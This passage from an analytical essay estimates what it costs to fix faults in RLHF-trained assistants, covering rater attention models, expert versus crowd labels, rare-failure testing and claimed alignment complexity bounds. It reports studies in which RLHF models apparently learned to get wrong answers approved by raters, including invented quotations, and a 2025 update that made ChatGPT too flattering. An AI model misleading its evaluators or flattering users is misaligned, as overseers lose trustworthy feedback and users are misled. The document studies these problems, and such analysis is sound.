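The parallel is weaker for a particular company's decision. Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, whereas a company has one problem of one size. Aaronson discusses a version of this difficulty using chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10^60 steps, but the theory formally treats the problem as easy because the board's size, and therefore the number of steps, is fixed. He replies that such cases are rare enough in practice for growth rates to have "explanatory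 force until proven otherwise". Computer scientists have decades of experience to support that reply, but nobody has a comparable record for human feedback.

A cost that grows efficiently can still be unaffordable. The cost of expert labels grows linearly with the number of comparisons, which a complexity theorist would call efficient, but the total can still reach $300 million. The boundary between cheap and cost-bound also depends on the buyer's wealth, unlike Cobham's boundary, which is the same for everyone.

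In both fields, the best known method may not be the best possible one. The best known methods for splitting a large number into its prime factors are inefficient, but no one has proved that an efficient method doesn't exist. Similarly, a fix that costs $12.5 million shows only that C(ε) is at most $12.5 million. Calling a fault cost-bound therefore usually means that every *known* fix is too expensive. It is sometimes easier to show that a fault belongs to the third class, because a proof like the one by Zhao and colleagues can establish that a certain kind of data will never contain the answer.

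### Hard and soft constraints

Political philosophers face a similar problem when critics dismiss a reform as unrealistic. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests, which Hamlin quotes. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an outcome is feasible for someone only if no hard constraint prevents them from bringing it about. The second ranks one outcome as more feasible than another if the people concerned would be more likely to achieve it if they tried, given the soft constraints they face.

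Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts the laws of logic and of nature among the hard constraints, and economic, institutional and cultural conditions among the soft ones. She writes the second test as

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

where SF(O) is the degree of feasibility of an outcome O, and the right-hand side is the probability of O given the best action available to anyone. It is tempting to match hard constraints with faults that no budget removes, and soft constraints with cost-bound faults.

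This match fails in two places. The second test measures the chance of success, not the price. If panels of experts were certain to fix the assistant for $300 million, a company with the money would have a 100% chance of succeeding, just as it would with a reliable $130,000 fix. Lawford-Smith recognises this distinction in her example of a vineyard whose grapes will spoil unless someone flies in pickers from several countries away. She argues that saving the harvest is feasible but may not be worth the cost, which she treats as a separate judgement. A cost-bound fault, however, is defined entirely by cost.

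Money can be a hard constraint too. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a construction project that has exhausted its budget and every means of raising more, although such a constraint may disappear later. A start-up that cannot raise $12.5 million is in that position, but a large developer is not. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) considers a related objection from the philosopher David Wiens, that money and institutions are finite and so place hard limits on what people can do. Silva replies that the relevant resources are those of the particular agent. A United States senator can help pass a healthcare bill just by voting for it, while campaigners would need a great deal of time and money to have the same effect.

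Silva's reply suggests that anyone who calls a fault cost-bound should say who would pay to fix it. The start-up and the large developer may face the same C(ε) but have very different values of B. Lawford-Smith also does not count an agent's own reluctance as a constraint, so a fix that a company could afford but won't pay for is still feasible for it.

Hamlin points out that several actions can each be feasible alone but not together, which applies directly to feedback. Suppose a company can spend $1 million and its assistant has four faults that would each cost $400,000 to fix. Each fault is cheap to fix by the definition above, but the company can fix only two. Silva prefers to assess each goal separately and then look at combinations. That order works for feedback too, as long as the company completes the second step.

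### Whether every engineering problem is cost-bound

An engineer might object that the middle category, problems that are costly to fix, is too broad to be useful. Builders can make any bridge a little stronger, and programmers can remove a few more bugs from any program, if someone pays them. If the standard is strict enough, every engineering problem has a fix that costs more than anyone wants to spend, so putting a limitation of RLHF in this category tells us very little.

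The objection fails because C(ε) grows at very different rates for different cost-bound faults as the tolerance becomes stricter. Making careless slips ten times rarer took nine raters per comparison instead of five, which raised the cost by a factor of 1.8. In the crowd example, cutting the part of the error that shrinks with more labels to a tenth of its size costs ten times as much. Measuring a failure rate ten times more precisely costs about a hundred times as much, so narrowing the margin from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the cost from $180,000 to about $18 million.

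Some costs could grow much faster still. Suppose the right advice depends on several yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as a pregnancy or an allergy, and the advice for one combination of facts can't be inferred from the advice for any other. Getting one expert label for each combination would take 1,024 labels for ten facts and cost about $100,000. Twenty facts would cost about $105 million, and thirty about $107 billion. This is a worst case, because most medical facts don't interact so thoroughly and a reward model can usually apply what it learned from one kind of patient to another.

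The growth rate also determines how much a lower price would help. If expert labels fell from $100 to $10, a company with a fixed budget could make the part of its crowd-style error that shrinks with more labels ten times smaller. In the patient example, the same price cut would let a company with $100,000 handle thirteen facts instead of ten. Both faults are cost-bound at a strict enough tolerance, but cheaper labels could realistically solve the first, while the second would remain too expensive for nearly everyone to solve.

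## What more expert and more careful raters can fix

A company can try to reduce its assistant's mistakes by hiring raters who know more, or by giving its current raters more time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a model of what this spending buys. It draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people pay attention only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a real amount Δ, the difference a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Under limited attention, the rater's choice follows

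log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = η + β × Δ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the real difference affects the choice. The default η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as which answer appears first or which has the more familiar format. If β is 1 and η is 0, the equation is the Bradley-Terry rule. Xing treats the equation as a working assumption because the economic theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply it.

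A comparison can be hard because the two answers are close in quality, or because they differ a lot but the difference is hard to spot, like a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph. If the quality difference Δ is 0.1 and the raters' sensitivity β is 1, the log-odds are 0.1 and raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. The result is the same if Δ is 1 and β is 0.1. Because the labels look the same in both cases, a standard reward model scores the answers as about equally good. This does little harm if they really are close, but if one contains a wrong dose, the assistant barely learns to avoid that error.

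When raters are only weakly sensitive to quality, a default can lead most of them to choose the worse answer. Suppose the answer that lists warning signs for a baby's cough is better by 1, crowd workers have a β of 0.1, and the other answer's warm tone shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in its favour. The total is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so only 40% choose the better answer, as in the earlier example. Doctors with a β of 1 could like the warm tone just as much and still choose correctly 62% of the time, because their total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Some defaults are easy to remove. If raters favour whichever answer they see first, the company can show each answer first to half of them. Tone is harder to remove because the company would have to rewrite the answer.

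### How many labels it takes to find the better answer

Suppose the company knows that two answers differ by δ but not which is better, and wants at most a probability α of getting it wrong. If there is no default, Xing proves that the number of independent labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

The denominator is the average evidence from one label, and the numerator is a minimum amount of evidence needed for an error rate of α. For small x, tanh(x) is almost equal to x.

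With δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. If β is 1, the denominator is about 0.46, and the company needs at least 4 labels. If β is 0.1, the denominator falls to about 0.005 and the minimum rises to 325. If β is 0, the labels contain no evidence, so no number of them is enough. The table adds two values in between and shows the cost at the crowd price of $1.30.

| Crowd's β | Chance that one label is right | Minimum labels | Cost |
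|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | $5.20 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 82 | $107 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | About $420 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 1,297 | About $1,690 |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough | No sum is enough |

Experts with a β of 1 would need at least 4 labels, which cost $400 at $100 each. If crowd workers can see the difference just as well, hiring experts wastes money. If the crowd's β is 0.1, the two groups cost almost the same.

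These are minimums. A simple majority vote needs 11 expert labels ($1,100) or about 1,080 crowd labels ($1,400) to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The bound also assumes that the company knows β and that raters err independently. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart, also assumes independence and describes its estimates as best-case for that reason.

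Developers rarely buy hundreds of labels for a single pair of answers. They usually spread labels over many pairs and let the reward model combine them. Xing shows that a similar limit applies there, because the result depends on the total information in the labels, which grows roughly with the sum of their β². A thousand labels with a β of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten with a β of 1.

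### When experts are worth their price

The bound leads to a simple rule for choosing between experts and a crowd. When βδ is small, tanh(βδ/2) is about βδ/2, so the minimum number of labels is approximately

n ≈ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

The cost is n times the price of a label. Both groups face the same α and δ, so these cancel, and experts are cheaper when

expert price / crowd price < (expert β / crowd β)²

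An expert label at $100 costs 77 times as much as a crowd label at $1.30. The number of labels needed falls with the square of β, so experts are worth the extra money only if their β is at least 8.8 times the crowd's. A β ten times as high is just enough. If it is only five times as high, it takes four expert labels, costing $400, to match 82 crowd labels costing $107. If an expert label costs $20, a β about four times the crowd's is enough.

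The same rule applies to paying one group of raters to work more slowly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took about 57 seconds to judge an item and then another four and a half to five minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. Choosing and explaining together took about six times as long as choosing alone, so a company that paid by the hour would need β to rise about two and a half times to justify the extra pay. Because the evaluators explained themselves only after choosing, these timings don't show how much slower reasoning improves the choice.

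The rule fails if the crowd favors the wrong answer by default, as with the warm reply about the cough. The crowd is then useless at any price, and experts are worth paying for even if they do only slightly better than guessing.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Differences in attention can also mislead a reward model even when most raters choose correctly. Xing gives an example in which raters have no default and compare three answers, A, B and C, whose real qualities are 2, 1 and 0. A is long and technical, so β is only 0.1 when raters compare it with B and 0.05 when they compare it with C. They easily see that B is better than C, so β is 0.5 for that pair.

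The log-odds are then 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Raters choose A 52.5% of the time against either rival, and B over C 62% of the time, so every majority is right. However, the reward model has to give each answer a single number. If A is 0.1 ahead of B, and B is 0.5 ahead of C, then A should be 0.6 ahead of C, but in the raters' choices it is only 0.1 ahead. No three numbers fit all three gaps, so training settles on about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. This ranks B first, because its large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. Xing finds the same reversal even with stronger preferences, when raters choose A over each rival 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time.

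More labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking. The simpler method of counting wins would rank A first, because A wins both of its comparisons. But this method requires raters to compare the answers directly, and developers use reward models largely to score answers that nobody has compared.

If raters may also have defaults, counting wins is unreliable too. Xing proves that any set of real qualities, even one that puts C first, can produce exactly the same choices given the right defaults. A larger reward model or more labels collected in the same way cannot show which set is true. The company needs a different kind of information, such as choices that people make with more attention.

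Paying for that attention on only some comparisons can cause the same fault. Suppose crowd workers have a β of 0.1 for all three pairs. The log-odds are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which are consistent, and the reward model ranks A first. If the company then replaces the crowd with experts, whose β is 1, for the comparison of B with C only, the log-odds for that pair rise to 1.0. A reward model fitted to all the labels together now gives A about 0.5 and B about 0.7, so the better labels have wrongly put B above A. The company can avoid this by recording who gave each label and estimating β separately for each group. This matters for any plan to send only the difficult questions to specialists.

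### Votes and response times

Xing tests the model on two existing datasets. The first contains votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two AI models. If a single score described each model's quality, the log-odds would add up around every loop of models, which they failed to do for A, B and C. Xing kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Even the best-fitting set of single scores left about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it produced 4.2% or more in fewer than one in a hundred simulations.

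This misfit is small compared with the three-answer example, where the corresponding share is 31%. It also need not come from inattention, as Xing acknowledges, because different users vote on different questions. One model may beat another at poetry and lose to it at programming, and the combined votes can then form loops even if everyone pays full attention. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The Arena data are therefore good evidence that a single score doesn't fit perfectly, but only weak evidence that limited attention is the reason.

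The second dataset comes from a visual perception experiment in which 25 people made a total of 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so Xing could compare each choice with the true difference and measure β directly. β ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. By the squared rule, about 36 labels from the least sensitive participant are worth one from the most sensitive, even though the task needs no training.

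Participants also answered faster when the difference was larger, taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Response time gives only a little information about the size of the difference, though more than the choice alone, which gives almost none. Xing suggests that companies record how long raters take, which would cost very little.

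Xing cautions that judging bars differs from judging preferences, and that difficulty affects how long people take. Response times may also be least useful for hidden errors, because a rater who never notices the wrong dose may choose quickly and confidently. With bars, the difference is visible, so a slow answer suggests that the two are hard to tell apart.

### What more time achieves

Xing's equation doesn't specify how much β rises when raters have more time, so that has to come from experiments. To show that more time is not enough, Casper and colleagues cite an experiment from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). People were asked to list the flaws in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, with no time limit. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that another person had planted. Unaided readers found it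 only 27% of the time, and even with AI-written criticisms they found it 45% of the time.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears against paying readers to spend more time. Readers could take as long as they liked, but their instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and the experiment didn't compare groups paid to spend different amounts of time. The planted flaws were also designed to escape notice, so the 27% is a better guide to deceptive answers than to ordinary mistakes.

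The company might get more from these readers by asking them to list flaws than by taking a majority vote. If five readers each have an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them finds it 79% of the time, but three or more find it only 13% of the time, so a majority vote would usually miss it. A list would include it, but someone would then have to check the list. The people who wrote the summaries judged about a quarter of the unaided readers' criticisms to be invalid. The 79% figure is optimistic because real readers tend to overlook the same things.

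*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied raters under strict time limits. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They approved 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF, depending on the setup, and 65% to 70% afterwards, although the model had become hardly any more accurate. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of faulty programs they approved rose from 30% to 48% after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

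The time limit probably caused many of the mistakes about the passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people need around fifteen minutes to read, about five times as long as the raters had. The correct answers came from small groups of people who had read the passages without a time limit, so people with enough time could answer these questions. However, those groups had not seen the trained model's arguments, which sometimes contained invented quotations and statistics. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so their results don't show how quickly the errors would fall.

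Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the study's main conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They report that the original code cut the passages so short that the model could not have determined the right answer to at least 86% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the three setups and used a newer model, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

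The challenge greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on how well the raters judged answers. Regardless of how the model came to write its arguments, people with three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers presented with those arguments.

More time also does little good if raters spend it on the wrong task. In *JudgmentBench*, the legal study whose costs appeared earlier, lawyers judged work that an AI model had produced at three intended levels of quality. When they chose the better of two documents, they took a median of 1.9 minutes and picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents separately against a detailed marking scheme, they took 4.7 minutes per document, and the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time.

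Combining several lawyers' quick choices, about 17 for each pair of quality levels per task, produced rankings that closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.91. Partly random disagreements are therefore fairly cheap to fix, even among experts.

This result is harder to interpret because the better documents were usually longer. A follow-up experiment suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If none of that share counts as real judgement, their accuracy falls from 67% to about 56%, and the minimum number of labels rises from 7 to about 60. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer. Still, part of what a company pays lawyers for may be only a preference for longer documents.

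### What more expertise achieves

Experts and ordinary readers sometimes reach opposite conclusions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When an AI model imitated an author from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers preferred passages by human writers, with odds of nearly eight to one on writing quality, but the general readers preferred the AI's passages. The trained readers also agreed with one another moderately well (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the general readers agreed barely more than chance would produce (0.08).

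The general readers may have been applying different standards rather than being careless. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that readers fall into two main groups. One, mostly lay readers, gives more weight to rich vocabulary and ease of reading, while the other, mostly experts, cares more about how a text develops its themes. For these readers, the quality difference Δ depends on who is judging. Before paying for experts, a company therefore has to decide whether it wants their standards, which is easy when they are checking a drug dose but much harder when they are judging a short story.

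The advantage of expertise can also shrink as AI models improve. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the human text for its quality more often than lay readers did, by 38.7 percentage points. After the AI model had trained on an author's own books, the gap fell to 6.7 points, mostly because the experts moved towards the AI. The AI may have become as good as the human writers, or its remaining weaknesses may have become too subtle for even experts to notice. By Xing's argument, we can't tell which from the experts' choices alone.

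Related experiments ask people whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The right answer is known, though the task doesn't test whether people can judge the text's quality. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), inexperienced people did no better than chance, while five people who often used such tools were highly accurate. The relevant expertise was familiarity with the tool, which is much more common than a medical degree. The experts earned $2 per text, or about $15 to $30 an hour, which was still too expensive for a larger sample.

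Practice with feedback can also help. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) usually found the AI's text easier to read, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text. This assumption misled participants less when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Such feedback is cheap, but the company needs examples whose correct answers it already knows.

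Professional qualifications don't guarantee that a rater can tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments that tested this. In one, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written advice from advice by experts. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Hiring these professionals to find AI-written text would have cost a company more than hiring a crowd and achieved little.

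Hiring better raters also leaves some disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how human coders, crowd workers and AI models classify texts for research. The crowd workers agreed less with the human coders than the coders did with one another, but the coders also agreed less among themselves on the less reliable tasks. A company could avoid the crowd workers' lower agreement by hiring people like the coders instead. Where the coders themselves disagree, it would probably do better to define its categories more clearly or accept that some texts fit more than one.

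In these experiments, spending more helped most with random slips, which fall as more raters take part, and with faults that only experienced people notice. Hiring experts did little about differences of taste or differences that the experts could not see either. The effect of giving raters more time is harder to assess because none of these studies randomly assigned raters different amounts of time. A company would have to run its own trial to learn whether taking fifteen minutes per label is worth five times the cost of taking three.

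### When there are too few experts

The worked examples assume that an expert label costs $100 however many the company buys, which is reasonable for a small order from a large profession. But suppose a company wants doctors to judge 100,000 comparisons, and each takes half an hour, as in the medical study with detailed criteria. That is 50,000 hours of work. The clinicians who wrote marking schemes for medical records each gave about two hours a week, and at that pace the company would need 500 doctors for 50 weeks. A country may have thousands of general practitioners who could help. But if the questions concern a rare disease that only 100 specialists understand, the work would take almost five years even if all of them took part.

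Higher pay can persuade some specialists to work more hours, but the cost rises faster than the number of labels. Suppose 20 specialists will each label one case for $100, and a 21st will do it only for $200. If the company has to pay everyone the same, its bill rises from $2,000 to $4,200, so the last label adds $2,200. Two companies competing for the same specialists would push the price up further.

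The thirty people in the earlier example who can judge a certain kind of proof would supply only about 60,000 hours a year even if they gave up all other work. A company that needs more has to wait while new experts train, probably with some of the same thirty people as their teachers. Until the new experts are ready, the company can't fix a fault that needs more hours than the thirty can supply, however much it pays, even though each individual label has a price.

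No living person can judge some answers from what raters see, such as the treatment design in the earlier example. For these answers, β is zero for everyone, and Xing's bound gives no finite number of labels that would be enough, whatever the budget.

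## The cost of covering rare failures and diverse people

Raters who judge every answer correctly can still miss rare failures, because they see only some of the answers. Suppose the medical assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A company that checks 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous advice. But if patients start ten million conversations a day, about ten of them will contain it.

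### Ruling out a rare failure

If the true failure rate is p and the company checks n randomly chosen outputs, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the company needs enough failure-free checks to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the approximation is very accurate for large samples. The table shows the cost with one judgement per output.

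| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free checks | Crowd price | Expert price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,900 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $39,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $3.9 million | $300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $3.9 billion | $300 billion |

An assistant has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has a 22% chance of completing 3 million checks without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. The company could allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4.7 million checks.

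Earlier evidence can reduce these numbers. If the company treats a million failure-free outputs from the previous version as equally relevant, it needs only 2 million new ones. That assumption is risky because an update can introduce new faults, as one did in 2025 when it made ChatGPT too flattering.

Passing the test also does not fix the fault. A random sample of 3 million outputs would contain about three examples of a one-in-a-million failure, which is very little to train on. To collect 1,000 examples this way, the company would have to check a billion outputs, which would cost $1.3 billion with crowd workers or $100 billion with experts.

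### Wrong labels, changing use and attackers

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only a share s of failures, the company needs 3/(s × p) checks, and if they can't see the failure at all, no number of checks is enough. The unaided readers looking for planted flaws in summaries found 27% of them. At that rate, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about 11 million checks, or $14 million at the crowd price.

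False alarms are easier to handle. If reviewers wrongly flag one acceptable output in a thousand, 3 million checks produce about 3,000 false alarms, and an expert could review them all for $300,000. Industrial inspectors face the same problem, and the standard ASTM (2009) allows for misclassification when a sample contains no defects. The problem is harder when experts disagree about what counts as a failure. If they disagree as often as OpenAI's clinicians did, a failure rate of one in a million has no clear meaning. The company would have to define the failure more narrowly, for example as recommending a dose above a published maximum.

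The test cases must also resemble real use. Suppose questions about pregnancy make up 0.1% of the test but 10% of conversations after the company advertises to expectant parents. Only 3,000 of the 3 million checks are about pregnancy, and they can only rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand on that subject. The overall failure rate could be as high as about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate the company thought it had ruled out.

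The assumption fails for attackers, because they choose their inputs. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion conversations may work every time for someone who knows it, and that person can post it online. The company can apply the rule to attempted attacks instead. If 3,000 independent attempts by skilled testers all fail, it can be 95% confident that such testers succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. At $100 an attempt, this costs $300,000. But the result is weak evidence about attackers with better methods, and 10,000 real attempts at that rate could still produce ten successes.

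### The alignment trilemma

The costs described so far grow in proportion to how rare the failure is. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that costs grow exponentially once a developer also wants to represent everyone. They imagine raters in San Francisco who find a direct answer helpful and raters in Tokyo who find it rude. Adding both views to the training data makes the reward model noisier, and the usual remedies for noise move the AI model back towards the majority view.

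They call the conflict the alignment trilemma, because they argue that no form of RLHF can have three properties at once. The first property is representativeness. If V_h(π) is how highly person h values the behaviour of a trained model π, and V̂(π) is the estimate that comes from the reward model, then

|average of V_h(π) over the population − V̂(π)| ≤ ε

Tractability means that the numbers of labels and of computing steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Robustness concerns disturbances, such as manipulated prompts, corrupted labels or changes in use. If a is a disturbance drawn from the set of possible ones, the population's average valuation must stay above a minimum with high probability:

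P(average of V_h(π; a) ≥ V_min) ≥ 1 − δ

According to Sahoo and colleagues, achieving both representativeness and robustness takes a number of operations at least proportional to

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

Here d is the number of dimensions along which contexts vary. If each dimension is a yes-or-no fact, there are 2^d possible contexts.

The paper proposes three ways to relax the requirements. A developer can aim for a core set of about 30 values, such as human rights, instead of a million cultural preferences. It can defend against about 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2^100 possible contexts. For critical uses such as medical diagnosis, it can accept the exponential cost, as in the paper's example of a single highly reliable system trained on a billion samples. A billion crowd labels would cost $1.3 billion. But a billion is about 2^30, so those labels would cover each combination of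 30 yes-or-no facts once. The paper places the start of the intractable range higher, at around 50 dimensions.

### Problems with the claimed bound

Sahoo and colleagues write that they prove the bound, but their paper contains no derivation. It states the trilemma informally and never defines κ. On the conference checklist, they answered "yes" to the question of whether every theoretical result has a complete proof. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they describe the results as "complexity sketches" whose worst-case reasoning may overstate the cost in particular settings. Workshop position papers often omit proofs, but without one the bound should count as a conjecture.

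The formula also puts n in the denominator, although n is the size of the population elsewhere in the paper. Taken literally, this implies that a developer would need less work to represent eight billion people than to represent a million, which is the opposite of what the paper argues.

It also matters that the bound counts operations, not labels. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, a million people, 50 dimensions and κ set to 1, the formula gives about 10^16 operations, the lower end of the paper's range of 10^16 to 10^51. If an operation is one arithmetic step, a single modern AI chip can do 10^16 of them in around ten seconds. If each operation required a human label, the labels would cost about a hundred times the world's annual economic output at crowdworker prices. At the upper end, 10^51 steps are out of reach for any computer, so the argument depends heavily on how many dimensions a real problem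 has, which the paper doesn't estimate.

### How many people a company has to ask

Representativeness as Sahoo and colleagues define it is surprisingly cheap to check. It requires only an accurate estimate of a population average, and pollsters estimate such averages from samples. For one fixed policy (a trained model's way of responding) and ratings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − α, if the number of randomly chosen people is at least

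log(2/α) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 people. Each person could rate one randomly chosen conversation. The population's size doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for a city or the whole world. At the crowd price of $1.30 each, the ratings cost about $24,000. Finding randomly chosen people in every country would cost much more, but even at $100 each the total is only $1.8 million.

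An average can be accurate even when the assistant treats a minority badly. If 90% of people rate the assistant 1 and the other 10% rate it 0, the average is 0.9, and a reward model that estimates 0.9 is perfectly representative under the definition. The definition therefore misses the problem in the example of San Francisco and Tokyo. Estimating the average separately for 200 countries would be closer to what Sahoo and colleagues seem to want. That would take about 3.7 million ratings, which would cost $4.8 million at the crowd price.

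They also claim that developers currently collect only 1,000 to 10,000 samples, and they give similar figures for comparisons and annotators. Published figures suggest many more comparisons. The Skywork reward-model project collected around 100,000 human labels, and the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller data contract would buy about 385,000 crowd labels. But fewer than twenty annotators produced the Skywork labels. The paper's estimate is therefore too low for comparisons and, at least in this case, far too high for annotators. This supports the paper's concern about representation, since twenty people can't represent the world however many labels they produce.

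True global representation would need 10 to 100 million samples, by the paper's estimate. At crowdsourcing prices, those samples would cost $13 million to $130 million, which the largest developers could afford.

### Whether the adversary drives the result

Sahoo and colleagues describe robustness in two incompatible ways. Their definition allows the model to fail on a small share of randomly drawn disturbances. But when they argue that the problem is intractable, they require the model to withstand the *worst* disturbance. They point out that finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

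Under the random version, the company can use the rule of three again. For δ = 0.001, it draws 3,000 disturbances and checks that the average rating stays above the minimum under every one. With 18,400 people for each disturbance, that is about 55 million ratings, or $72 million at the crowd price. Making all 3,000 estimates reliable at once roughly triples the total. The cost doesn't depend on how many disturbances exist, and it doesn't double with every new dimension.

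In the worst case, one combination of 50 yes-or-no facts leads to a fatal recommendation, and testing other combinations gives no clue to which one it is. A tester may then have to try nearly all 2^50 combinations. The number of tests grows exponentially because this case assumes that nearby combinations offer no clue and that an adversary can always find the fatal one. Developers can't dismiss this case, because real attackers do search for weaknesses, but attackers also have limited time and money.

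### Why more policies and contexts cost more

The polling calculation applies to one policy that the company chose before asking anyone. Training compares a huge number of policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated score, and that score is likely to be too high by luck. To keep the estimates accurate for K policies at once, the company needs log(2K/α)/(2ε²) ratings per policy. For a million policies this is about 87,500, less than five times the number for one.

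The logarithm greatly reduces the number of ratings needed if every policy can use the same ones. This is difficult in RLHF because different policies write different answers, and a rating applies only to the answer that the rater read. If each of the million policies needed its own ratings, the company would have to buy 87.5 billion ratings for about $114 billion. Developers avoid this by using a reward model to predict ratings for new answers, so the saving depends on how accurate those predictions are.

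Covering different contexts can cost more if, as in the earlier patient example, ratings for one combination of yes-or-no facts don't help predict those for another. With 18,400 crowd ratings for each combination, covering every combination would cost about $25 million for ten facts and $26 trillion for thirty.

### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, does provide proofs. He studies a group of N agents, which can be people or AI systems, who exchange messages about M objectives. They have to continue until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), shows that in some cases this takes at least on the order of

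M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if all the agents reason perfectly. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the paper's bound supports this only if the number of values is enormous. For one person and one AI system, with ε = 0.01 and a million objectives, the bound is about 27 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 27 million labels, which would cost around $35 million. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The framework also represents differences in people's beliefs better than differences in what they want, because all the agents share the same scoring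 function for each objective and disagree only about what score to expect.

Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible. Agents with unlimited computing power need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the largest number of states in any task. This bound grows only linearly with D, but a task with thirty yes-or-no facts already has about a billion states. For 1,000 agents, the N⁷ factor alone is 10^21.

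For agents with limited computing power, the guaranteed time grows exponentially with D. Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, in which the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper limit for one protocol, which requires the agents to be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. The protocol might take that long, but a better one could be much faster.

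Nayebi's stronger evidence is a lower bound for protocols in which agents learn about each other by sampling. He constructs a case where two agents' beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), so they need at least on the order of e^D samples to notice the difference. The reasoning resembles the rule of three, since finding something that occurs with probability p takes around 1/p samples. The number of samples is exponential in D because Nayebi makes the difference exponentially small. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million conversations, the same reasoning implies that finding it takes millions of conversations.

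Nayebi defends his idealised agents by arguing that real people and AI systems, who reason less well, can only find agreement harder. This is reasonable for the agents, but his lower bounds also rely on specially constructed problems, and an ordinary problem may be easy enough to make up for real agents' weaknesses. Much like Sahoo and colleagues, he advises developers to agree on a small set of values and concentrate on situations where mistakes are dangerous, instead of trying to cover everything equally.

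### Finite costs that nobody could pay

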